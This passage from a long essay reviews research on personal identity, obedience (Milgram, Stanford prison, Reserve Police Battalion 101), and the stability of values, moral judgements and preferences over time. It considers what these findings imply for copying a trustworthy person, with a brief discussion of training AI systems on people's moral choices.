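In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this after testing two patients with fully cut fibres. Wherever a shape appeared in view, both patients could report its presence and location equally well with the left hand, the right hand or in words. But they could not say whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that remaining pathways deeper in the brain could carry simple information across, and that one half of the brain can pick up cues from what the other makes the body do. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient who performed like anyone else on tests that usually reveal the split, even though the surgeon had spared only a small part of the corpus callosum.

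Pinto and Volz, with de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, agreed in *Split-Brain* (2020) that the evidence was not enough to settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Even on the classic view, separate experiences would not amount to separate characters. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that patients whose hand disobeys them, reaching for clothes they don't want to wear, treat it as an annoying limb and don't report another personality.

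People's idea of a true self also depends a good deal on what they admire. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about characters whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that the true self had emerged when they thought the change was for the better, and liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes were improvements. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character had the largest effect on their answers, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that Russians, Singaporeans and Colombians believe in a good true self about as much as Americans do, and so do people with a low opinion of humanity.

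People judge themselves in a similar way. Chen reports that participants felt much less authentic in a close relationship when they thought about how little they resembled their ideal self in it. How closely they resembled their usual self made little difference. This should worry anyone choosing a trustworthy person to copy. If an admired candidate once behaved cruelly, friends are likely to say that the cruelty didn't reflect who the candidate really is, and the candidate may sincerely agree.

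### More than several moods

Markus's and McConnell's theories make testable predictions about which words come to mind faster and when feedback about one self affects another. Some related predictions have failed. Patricia Linville proposed in the 1980s that people with many distinct selves would cope better with setbacks, because a setback to one self would leave the others intact. Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg's 2002 review of the research found mixed support for this, and almost no overall link between having many selves and wellbeing. Ainslie's theory predicts roughly when a preference will reverse. Schema modes are testable in principle, but the few experiments have had conflicting results. Bromberg, Schwartz and Lifton rely mainly on what people told them in therapy or interviews, and their theories are hard to refute. For example, if a patient denies having parts, a therapist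 can attribute the denial to one of those parts.

When people are sad, they remember sad things, expect less and think worse of themselves, so a joint shift in feelings, memories and self-image is no proof of another self. The idea of several selves explains more than mood does if a person's aims at dinner differ from her aims at work even when she is equally cheerful in both places, and if a single cue, such as her father's voice on the telephone, brings on the whole set of feelings, memories, self-image and aims. It explains still more if, in one state, she can't easily recall what she knows or has decided in another. The evidence for such barriers in healthy people is thin. They may be slower to think of themselves in a certain way, but they can usually do it when asked.

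Whether people keep their resolutions when their situation changes is a better test of whether they hold several selves than how unified they say they feel. Suppose Ruth resolves on the ward to tell her father that he should stop driving, and on Sunday she tells him, at the table where she normally never contradicts him. Then something she wanted in one state governed what she did in another. If for years she drops every such resolution once she leaves the hospital, "several selves" begins to describe her better than "one person in several moods", and it would matter a great deal which Ruth the copy's new surroundings brought out.

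## Whether authority and assigned roles can override a person's values

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested in a laboratory whether people would keep to their values under pressure. He chose a value that nearly everybody holds, that it is wrong to hurt someone who wants us to stop, and built a situation that pushed people to act against it.

When someone gives way to an authority or an assigned role and acts against a value they held, the situation may have changed the value, so that they no longer mind. Another value, such as helping science, may have outweighed it. Or they may still think the value should come first but fail to act on it. These cases should look different from outside. People whose values had changed would be calm and would carry on once nobody was pushing them. People acting on a competing value would defend what they did and try to do it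 properly. People who failed to act on a value they still held would be unhappy, and a little help might be enough to make them stop.

### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes a version with 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. They had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory, and received $4.50, which was theirs whatever happened. A session ran like this:

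1. The volunteer met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. They drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role.
2. In the next room, the learner sat strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
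3. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and gave him a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX".
4. The learner, who felt nothing, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.
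5. If the teacher balked, the experimenter replied with up to four prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Milgram asked 14 Yale psychology students how many of 100 Americans would give the strongest shock, and their average guess was 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five stopped there, and nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts. With only 40 people, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 50% to 78%, but even 50% is far above the students' guess.

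Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. One confident businessman was close to collapse within 20 minutes and muttered that he wanted it to stop, but went on to 450 volts. Others stayed calm throughout. When interviewed, the men rated the pain of the last shocks for the learner at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Milgram concluded that the men were often acting against their own values, although the experimenter could not punish them for leaving.

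Milgram designed the procedure to make leaving hard. While planning it, he raised the number of switches from 12 to 30, which made each step smaller, according to *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020), a review of what researchers found when Yale opened his archive. A man who has just given a 300-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give 315, and refusing would more or less admit that the previous shock was wrong too.

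### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment with 780 people, though textbooks usually report that about two-thirds obeyed. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. In these, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the end, so most people refused at some point. In the version the paper treats as the baseline, the learner screamed and protested from the next room instead of pounding on the wall, and 62.5% obeyed, about the same as in the version with pounding. In some of the other versions, obedience was very different.

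| How the version differed from the baseline | People | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 40 | 37 (93%) |
| Two other "teachers" urged the participant on | 40 | 29 (73%) |
| All the participants were women | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Baseline | 40 | 25 (63%) |
| It took place in a dingy office in Bridgeport, not at Yale | 40 | 19 (48%) |
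| The learner sat in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 40 | 1 (3%) |

Haslam and colleagues described each version by 14 features and found that eight were independently linked to obedience. More people went to the end when the experimenter gave explicit orders, stayed in the room and did not contradict a second experimenter. Fewer did so when other teachers refused, when the learner was close by or was a friend or relative, or when they had to press the switch themselves. Oddly, people obeyed an ordinary man slightly more than a scientist once the other features were allowed for, but Haslam and colleagues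 suspect this result is unreliable because the features overlap. Yale's prestige, the participant's sex and the learner's mention of a weak heart made no reliable difference.

Two of the versions were the same except that different actors played the learner and the experimenter. Obedience was 65% in one and 50% in the other, so a 15-point gap between two rows of the table may not be meaningful. The gaps between the top and bottom rows are far too large to dismiss this way.

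Psychologists call a situation strong when its pressures are so clear that most people act alike. Milgram's baseline was not strong in this sense, because it split people roughly 60 to 40. We can calculate from the counts for all 21 versions that differences between them account for about 23% of the variance in who went to the end. The other 77% is variation among people who faced the same version. Some of that must come from chance, mood and how much each person believed the set-up, but lasting differences in character could account for much of it.

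### Replications that stop at 150 volts

University ethics rules now make Milgram's full procedure very hard to repeat, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version that Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. A person willing to go on after the learner's demand would therefore probably have gone all the way. Of Burger's 40 Californian participants, 28 were willing (70%, compared with Milgram's 82.5%), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Burger had screened out people who might find the procedure too distressing, and had told everyone several times that they could leave and keep their $50.

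In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published a similar study of 80 people in 2017, and 90% of them pressed all ten switches, which went up to 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found the same rate among 40 new participants. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only marks answers and doesn't teach. When participants had to teach the learner the words before testing him, obedience seemed to fall, although the results only partly supported the prediction. This fits Milgram's finding that people hurt a friend or relative much less readily than a stranger.

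These studies show that most people still obey in the early stages of Milgram's procedure, even in a different century and country. They cannot show how many would continue to the end, because the inference from 150 volts to 450 relies on Milgram's own data. A few replications outside this format went further, including a 2010 French television game show in which a presenter urged contestants to shock another player. Smeulers reports that the results resembled Milgram's.

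### Why they went on

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. On this account, the value against hurting people remains but is temporarily switched off. Smeulers says that most scholars find the theory unconvincing, and some of Milgram's own data count against it. He asked participants to divide the responsibility among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Obedient and defiant participants gave the experimenter almost the same share, 38% and 39%, but the obedient had shifted blame to the learner, giving him 25% compared with 13% among the defiant.

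Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam (a different Haslam from the one who led the 2014 synthesis) call their alternative engaged followership. In this theory, people act on competing values rather than obeying blindly. They continue because they identify with the experimenter and believe the research is worthwhile, and they stop when they identify more with the learner. In its favour, the prods that asked for cooperation worked better than the one that sounded like an order. In Burger's study, nobody continued after being told "You have no other choice." Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* quotes one of Milgram's defiant participants, who answered that he did have a choice because he had come of his own free will.

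But if people continued because they believed in science, we would expect the importance of the science to matter. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, varied where the experiment took place and whether they presented it as research. Neither change made a significant difference to obedience, but obedience at 150 volts is usually so high that it had little room to rise. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, tested engaged followership directly and concluded that identification with the experimenter could not explain disobedience on its own. Disobedience was also linked to a person's sense of responsibility and respect for authority.

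### Did they believe the shocks were real?

If participants realised that the learner's pain was faked, their obedience tells us little about their values. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how far participants had believed in that pain. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires, and that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Gina Perry, who led the work, thinks this reverses Milgram's conclusion, because people usually refused when they believed the suffering was real.

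In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris, whose situationism relies on experiments like Milgram's, dispute the view that participants obeyed because they thought the shocks were fake. They say that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would have been so upset by shocks they knew to be fake.

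A table in Milgram's 1974 book suggests why the two sides disagree about the same answers. Of those who defied the experimenter, 62.5% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, compared with 47.9% of those who obeyed. If we also count people who had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real, the figures are 85% and 74%. Combined with the overall rate of defiance, the first pair of figures means that about 62% of full believers defied the experimenter, compared with 48% of everyone else. (Perry's two and a half is presumably a ratio of odds, since these percentages are too close for believers to have been two and a half times as likely to defy.) So belief did make refusal more likely, but roughly 38% of those who said they were sure the learner was suffering still went to 450 volts.

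These answers also came after the event, when an obedient man had a good reason to remember having doubts. The interviews described in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not* (Jarrett, 2017) have the same problem. Of 46 obedient participants, 72% explained that the learner was not really being harmed. Some had probably guessed the truth, and others may have been repeating the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no permanent damage. Some may have been inventing an excuse, as people in the choice blindness experiments invented reasons for choices they had never made.

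### What the tapes reveal

Kaposi (2021), in *Please continue*, studied 140 recordings of Milgram's sessions, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The experimenter used "Please continue" far more often than the other three prods combined, and it almost always worked. When the experimenter tried to argue, participants tended to walk out. In one session the learner had just stopped screaming, and the woman giving the shocks asked whether he was all right. The experimenter told her to continue, and after a silence she gave the next shock. According to Smeulers, Perry, who also listened to the tapes, thought the experimenter often bullied people, inventing new prods and going well past the fourth prod, especially in the version with women. Kaposi found next to no aggressive coercion and thinks the harm came from the polite phrase, because it dismissed every worry the participants raised.

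David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings from four versions of Milgram's obedience experiment that were close to the baseline (*From legitimate to illegitimate violence*, *Political Psychology*, 2026). Petrova (2026) describes their findings in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For every shock, the participant, acting as teacher, was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant completed all five steps every time. They left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Participants who eventually quit broke the procedure in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

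Part of that gap may come from timing. Both groups made few mistakes early on and more as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit had fewer late shocks on which to make them. Even so, someone who talks over a learner's screams seems unlikely to be devoted to the study of memory. The tapes count against engaged followership, at least the version in which participants cared about the science. They fit better with participants trying to get an unbearable hour over with. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that we can't tell from a recording whether the mistakes came from stress, forgetfulness or a way of coping.

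### Who refused?

Anyone choosing a person to copy would want to know which traits, if any, predict refusal. In a study published in 1966, Alan Elms and Milgram brought back 20 obedient and 20 defiant participants for personality tests. The obedient men scored higher on authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to those in charge and favour harsh treatment of rule-breakers. The groups differed little on a standard clinical questionnaire. Burger found that people high in empathy expressed reluctance earlier but were no more likely to refuse, and that a strong desire for control was associated with refusal in one of two conditions. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarises these results as showing little or no effect.

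Eight months after the French game show, Laurent Bègue and colleagues had 66 of the contestants answer a personality questionnaire in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Contestants who were more conscientious and more agreeable, traits a selection panel would probably count in a candidate's favour, had given stronger shocks. The sample is small, and I would not rely much on the finding until somebody repeats it. But it makes sense, since a conscientious person finishes what they have agreed to do and an agreeable one dislikes letting down the host.

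*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* points out that research on which situations encourage disobedience is much further along than research on which people disobey. Milgram's studies show that people respond differently to the same pressure, but not whether those differences last. As in the seminarian study, Milgram tested each participant only once, so we don't know whether the 14 who refused in the first version would have refused a month later, or refused a different kind of order.

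### Guards and prisoners

Milgram's participants were given orders, but in August 1971 the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo seemed to show that a role could have the same effect without them. He set up a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners. The guards humiliated the prisoners, made them do push-ups and clean toilets with their hands, and locked some of them in a closet. Several prisoners broke down and went home early. Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks, and argued that the guards' aggression was a natural result of wearing the uniform.

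The researcher Thibault Le Texier examined Stanford's archive and interviewed 15 of the participants for a 2019 article in *American Psychologist*. He found that the guards had received instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that many of the rules came from an earlier mock prison that students had run in a dormitory. The guards did not know they were subjects of the experiment, and thought their job was to help the researchers get results from the prisoners. On one tape, the student playing the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher and says the study will help reform real prisons. The guard most notorious for cruelty has said he was playing a part borrowed from a film.

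Zimbardo replied in 2018, when these criticisms first became widely known. He said that asking a guard to be tough was not the same as telling him to be cruel, and that some guards went far beyond what he had asked for. He also argued that the instructions made the study more realistic, because real guards have superiors who want them to be firm. This is a fair defence against the charge of fraud, but in making it he gives up his original claim that a role alone was enough. Nobody can tell from the study how the guards would have behaved without the instructions. Zimbardo had also reported that only about a third of the guards behaved sadistically, while others were strict but fair and a few did the prisoners favours. The guard on the tape still wouldn't be harsh when someone in charge offered him a worthy cause for it.

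People who volunteer to live in a prison may also differ from other people. For a 2007 paper, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed newspaper advertisements for a psychological study and mentioned "prison life" in only some of them. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other version.

In December 2001 Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a prison study, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They put 15 men in a mock prison, five of them as guards, and did not lead either side. The guards disagreed about how to use their authority and never became a united group. Once the prisoners knew they could no longer be promoted to guard, they began to act together, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Both groups then set up a commune, which started to fall apart. Some of the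 men planned to take over and impose a harsher regime, and the researchers ended the study after eight days. Zimbardo objected that people who know they are on television don't behave naturally. This is true, and one group of 15 men could easily have turned out differently. But the study does show that assigning someone the role of guard is not enough to make him a tyrant.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

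Unlike Milgram's participants, guards have power of their own, and a copied person might have a great deal of it. Serena Chen and colleagues found in 2001 that power brought out differences that were already there. Students who sat in the professor's chair took on more of the boring work if they generally cared about others' needs, and less if they thought of relationships as an exchange of favours. Much of the research since then has asked people to remember a time when they had power, and its results have been fragile. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten well-known experiments with more than 3,000 people, found no clear sign that recalling power makes people worse at taking another's perspective. A 2015 study with 200 people failed to reproduce most of the effects of standing in a powerful posture that an experiment with 42 people had reported. The most useful evidence comes from games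 with real money. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some players decide everyone's pay, and found that leaders with more followers and more options took more for themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not stop them from taking more as the game went on. A panel that picked an honest person might therefore be wrong about how that person would behave after some time in power.

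### Values that don't reach action

There is little evidence that an hour in Milgram's laboratory made anyone want to hurt the learner. When participants could choose the voltage, only one in 40 gave the highest shock. In another version, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner urged them to go on, and all 20 stopped. Participants' distress also suggests that they did not want to hurt the learner. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, accepts that the experiments demonstrate the influence of situations, but argues that researchers selected and overinterpreted the results to support a gloomy view of human nature. The counts support the critique here, since most people in most versions either refused or gave the shocks unwillingly.

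Competing values are harder to rule out. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as feeling a conflict with one's own values and resolving it by complying. Milgram's list of reasons to comply includes the promise to take part, the payment, respect for Yale and the worthiness of research. On the tapes, the love of research looks weak, and moving the experiment out of Yale did not reliably change obedience. The promise, and the awkwardness of breaking it to someone's face, look stronger. Obedience fell to 23% when the experimenter left the room, although the participants had made the same promise to the same research. The fear of embarrassment that Sabini and Silver found in bystanders could explain the drop.

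Few people would say that avoiding an awkward scene matters more than a stranger's life. So I think most obedient participants still valued the learner's life but failed to act on that value, because a motive they would not have defended got in the way. Obedience fell to 10% when two fellow teachers refused, presumably because participants saw that they could leave, not because they had a new reason to care about the learner. Burger found no such effect, and 63% of people continued after seeing someone else refuse. But his participants saw only one refusal, and they only had to go past 150 volts to count as continuing. The motive that got in the way is as much a part of the person as the value it blocked, so Ruth's copy would have both her concern for patients and her dislike of arguments.

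Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies men who faced much worse orders for much longer, the roughly 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg in Reserve Police Battalion 101. At Józefów in occupied Poland, in July 1942, their commander ordered them to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out or hid once the shooting had begun, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it. The rest went on until they had killed about 1,500 people. Browning puts most weight on conformity, since a man who stepped out left the horrible work to his comrades. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong, and so avoided accusing the others. Daniel Goldhagen, using many of the same postwar interrogations,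 argued in 1996 that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. If so, the order conflicted with few of their values. The interrogations cannot settle the matter, because the men were talking to prosecutors some twenty years later and had good reason to hide such hatred.

Unlike the laboratory studies, Browning's account shows how people changed over months. Many of the men had been sick and shaken after Józefów. Later massacres troubled them less, and some became eager killers who volunteered for the hunts for Jews in hiding, while a minority went on avoiding the killing. If Browning is right, men who at first acted against their values ended up with different ones. Milgram's volunteers went home after about an hour, too soon for such a change, but a copy that took orders for years would have time for it.

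## Whether values, moral judgements and preferences hold steady over time

Browning's policemen seem to have ended up with different values, but only after months of killing. Defenders of a motivational core can reply that ordinary lives are different, and that most people keep caring about the same things even though they act differently in different places. On this view, a copy of Ruth would want what we expected it to want, even if its actions sometimes surprised us.

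Psychologists have tested this reply by asking the same people every few years what matters to them, and by asking people the same moral question twice, a few days apart. Economists have also repeatedly measured the same people's patience and appetite for risk.

### Ten values in a circle

Most research on values uses a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that people pursue across situations and rank by importance. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) defines the model's ten values, which fall into four groups.

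| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one often meets); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources); achievement (success by society's standards) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social rules); tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
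| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who cares a lot about power, for example, will usually care less about universalism. Nearly everyone wants some pleasure and some safety, so how a person ranks the values matters more than whether they hold them. Researchers therefore often subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings to find how important each value is relative to the others.

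In these terms, Ruth's telephone calls might come from benevolence and her silence at dinner from conformity. If these two values switched priority, she would act differently whenever they conflicted.

### Following people for 8 to 26 years

Many theorists have assumed that values settle by early adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* with two German panels, which surveyed the same people repeatedly. One panel followed 242 highly educated supporters of the peace movement from an average age of 28 to 46. The other, part of a large household survey, included 7,833 people who were about 21 at the start, only 22% of whom took part for all 26 years.

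*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) did the same for 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84, using nine of the ten values. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reanalysed the same survey up to 2019, using data from everyone aged 25 to 70 who had rated all the values at least once.

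| Who | Years | Rank-order stability | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 German peace activists | 18 | 0.48 to 0.69 between surveys 3½ years apart | On a nine-point scale, conservation rose by 0.49 and self-transcendence by 0.22; self-enhancement fell by 0.20 |
| 7,833 people from West Germany | 26 | 0.32 to 0.72 between surveys 2 to 9 years apart | On a four-point scale, openness fell by 0.43 and self-enhancement by 0.23 to 0.35; conservation rose by about 0.4 |
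| 1,599 Dutch people | 12 | 0.53 between surveys 1 to 3 years apart; 0.44 over the whole period | Mostly among the youngest, who came to care more about universalism and security and less about stimulation and power |
| 10,860 Dutch people | 11 | Not reported | Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year; stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 |

Leijen and colleagues also describe a study by Michele Vecchione and colleagues, who followed 107 young adults for eight years from the age of 21 or 22. Self-transcendence, conservation and power became more important to them, and achievement became less important. With so few people, any estimate of their rank-order stability would be uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction.

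The rise in conservation among the German household sample may be less interesting than it looks, because the survey measured conservation by how much people valued a happy partnership and having children. People naturally care more about those things at 45 than at 21. But the activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their average still rose by more than a third of a standard deviation.

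Young adults' values changed the most. Over 12 years, the average correlation between earlier and later values was 0.34 for Dutch Millennials and 0.47 for Baby Boomers. In the German household survey, it was about 0.45 over two years for people in their early twenties, but 0.64 over four years for people in their forties.

A correlation of 0.44 means that someone who cares more about, say, security than most people do has about a 65% chance of still being above average 12 years later. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, which means that a typical value moved about two places. If people had reordered the values at random, it would have moved nearly four. A quarter of people had a correlation below 0.47, and at least one person had almost reversed their ranking. As with personality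 profiles, these figures slightly overstate people's consistency, because most of the Dutch rank benevolence near the top and stimulation near the bottom.

On the raw figures, values are no steadier than traits. Trait scores correlate at about 0.68 over three years and usually at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten. The activists' values correlated at about 0.6 over three and a half years, and Dutch values at 0.44 over twelve. Average values may also change a little faster than average traits. Universalism in the larger Dutch sample rose by about 0.23 standard deviations in 11 years, while conscientiousness changed by about 0.08 and extraversion by about 0.13 over 12. Average Dutch scores on other values, such as benevolence and conformity, hardly changed.

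### How much of the movement is noise

In the Dutch survey, people's ratings in 2008 correlated 0.53 with their ratings a year later and 0.44 with their ratings 12 years later. If the one-year correlation fell short of 1 only because people had really changed, and they kept changing at the same rate, the 12-year correlation would be 0.53 to the 12th power, which is practically zero. Most of the one-year shortfall must therefore come from temporary influences, such as careless answers, an odd reading of a question or a bad week.

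We can use the two correlations to estimate how much lasting change there was. Suppose each one equals the reliability of the questionnaire multiplied by the true stability over that period. Dividing one by the other cancels the reliability:

0.44 / 0.53 ≈ 0.83

The estimated stability of people's underlying values was about 0.98 per year over the 11 years after the first year. Replication Index calculated the same yearly figure for personality traits.

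So much noise is plausible because the questionnaires are crude. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) analysed 80,814 people's answers to a common short questionnaire with two questions for each value. On a measure where 1 means the two questions are interchangeable, the pair for benevolence scored 0.79 but the pair for security only 0.29.

The other panels also suggest that lasting change accounts for the smaller part of the variation within people. In all of them, roughly half of the variance was within people, but steady trends over the years accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variance in the larger Dutch sample and about 3 to 10% in the German ones.

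This is good evidence for a stable core. However, questionnaire answers don't show whether someone ticked the wrong box or really cared less about power that month, so some of the change we subtract as noise may be real. Values also seem to change more when people's lives change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite correlations of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years, and the studies behind the lower figure looked at life changes such as migration. In an Australian study of stressful events, people's ratings of power correlated only 0.26 over two years. By contrast, most of the Dutch and German adults stayed in the same country and kept the same language throughout, and many probably stayed in the same town and job.

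### The same dilemma a week later

Even if a person's values are steady, they may not determine what the person thinks about a particular case. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) argues that if values anchor our moral judgements, we should at least judge the same case the same way twice. The researchers gave 288 people, mostly British, six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one death to prevent several others. In one, a bystander can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people.

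Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"), then rated it again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would recognise the stories. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.66 on average. Of all the ratings, 49% shifted and 14% reversed, crossing the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The reversals were usually large, averaging 3.6 points out of a possible 6.

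The reversals were spread widely among participants, 54% of whom reversed at least one judgement. If each dilemma's reversal rate had applied equally to everyone, we would expect about 59%. A selection panel would therefore have trouble finding candidates who never waver.

Some participants might have thought the cases over during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round after another 6 to 8 days, with 241 of the same people. The second and third ratings correlated at 0.74, and 12% of ratings reversed. A change made for a reason should last, but people who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for 19% of the reversals.

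Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error could explain the results. Participants earned a dollar for judging six far-fetched stories and may not have tried very hard. Another explanation is that many of them had no settled answer. Someone who cares about both saving more lives and not killing might favour one this week and the other next week, while caring about both as much as ever. As this explanation predicts, people reversed 20% of their judgements about the gas, which is a closer call for most people, but only 8% of their judgements about the surgeon.

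### Who should get the kidney

Some developers want AI systems to share out scarce resources in the way people think is right, and they usually survey people's moral views only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether one survey is enough. In their larger study they recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions over two weeks and asked them which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered.

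In three of the pairs, nearly everyone preferred the same patient. In one, the preferred patient would gain 20 years of life rather than 5 and had two elderly dependents rather than none. People gave their own usual answer to these pairs about 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided opinion, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers to a pair would score about 59%, because the measure counts whichever answer came up more often. So people had leanings on the divisive pairs, but went against them about one time in seven or eight.

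Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Each patient had a profile of eight facts, including past violent crimes, drinking habits and years on the waiting list. People changed their answers between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when, by their own standards, the two patients were closely matched, and when they weighed many of the facts. To a lesser degree, they were also less consistent when they took longer to decide, perhaps because people think longest about close calls.

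Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. People's standards may therefore have drifted somewhat even within two weeks. Some participants came to rely more and more on the fact they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired, and it isn't possible to tell which from their choices alone.

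The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI system on such answers. The researchers trained two kinds of model on each person's choices, and both made far more mistakes about the least consistent people than about the most consistent. One model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group. For three of the four sessions they trained on, predictions for that group also got worse as time passed. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or none of these. Copying the person does not remove the problem, because the copy might also judge the same case differently on different days.

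### Risk and patience

A person's willingness to take risks would matter a good deal if their copy had any power. Researchers measure it by asking people how willing they are to take risks or how often they do risky things such as smoking, or by having them choose between gambles. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined 358 of these measures from 33 panels with 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*.

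People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were nearly as stable as their Big Five scores, and most stable in middle age. These descriptions had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for reports of how often people did risky things and 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks. The reliability of the reports ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

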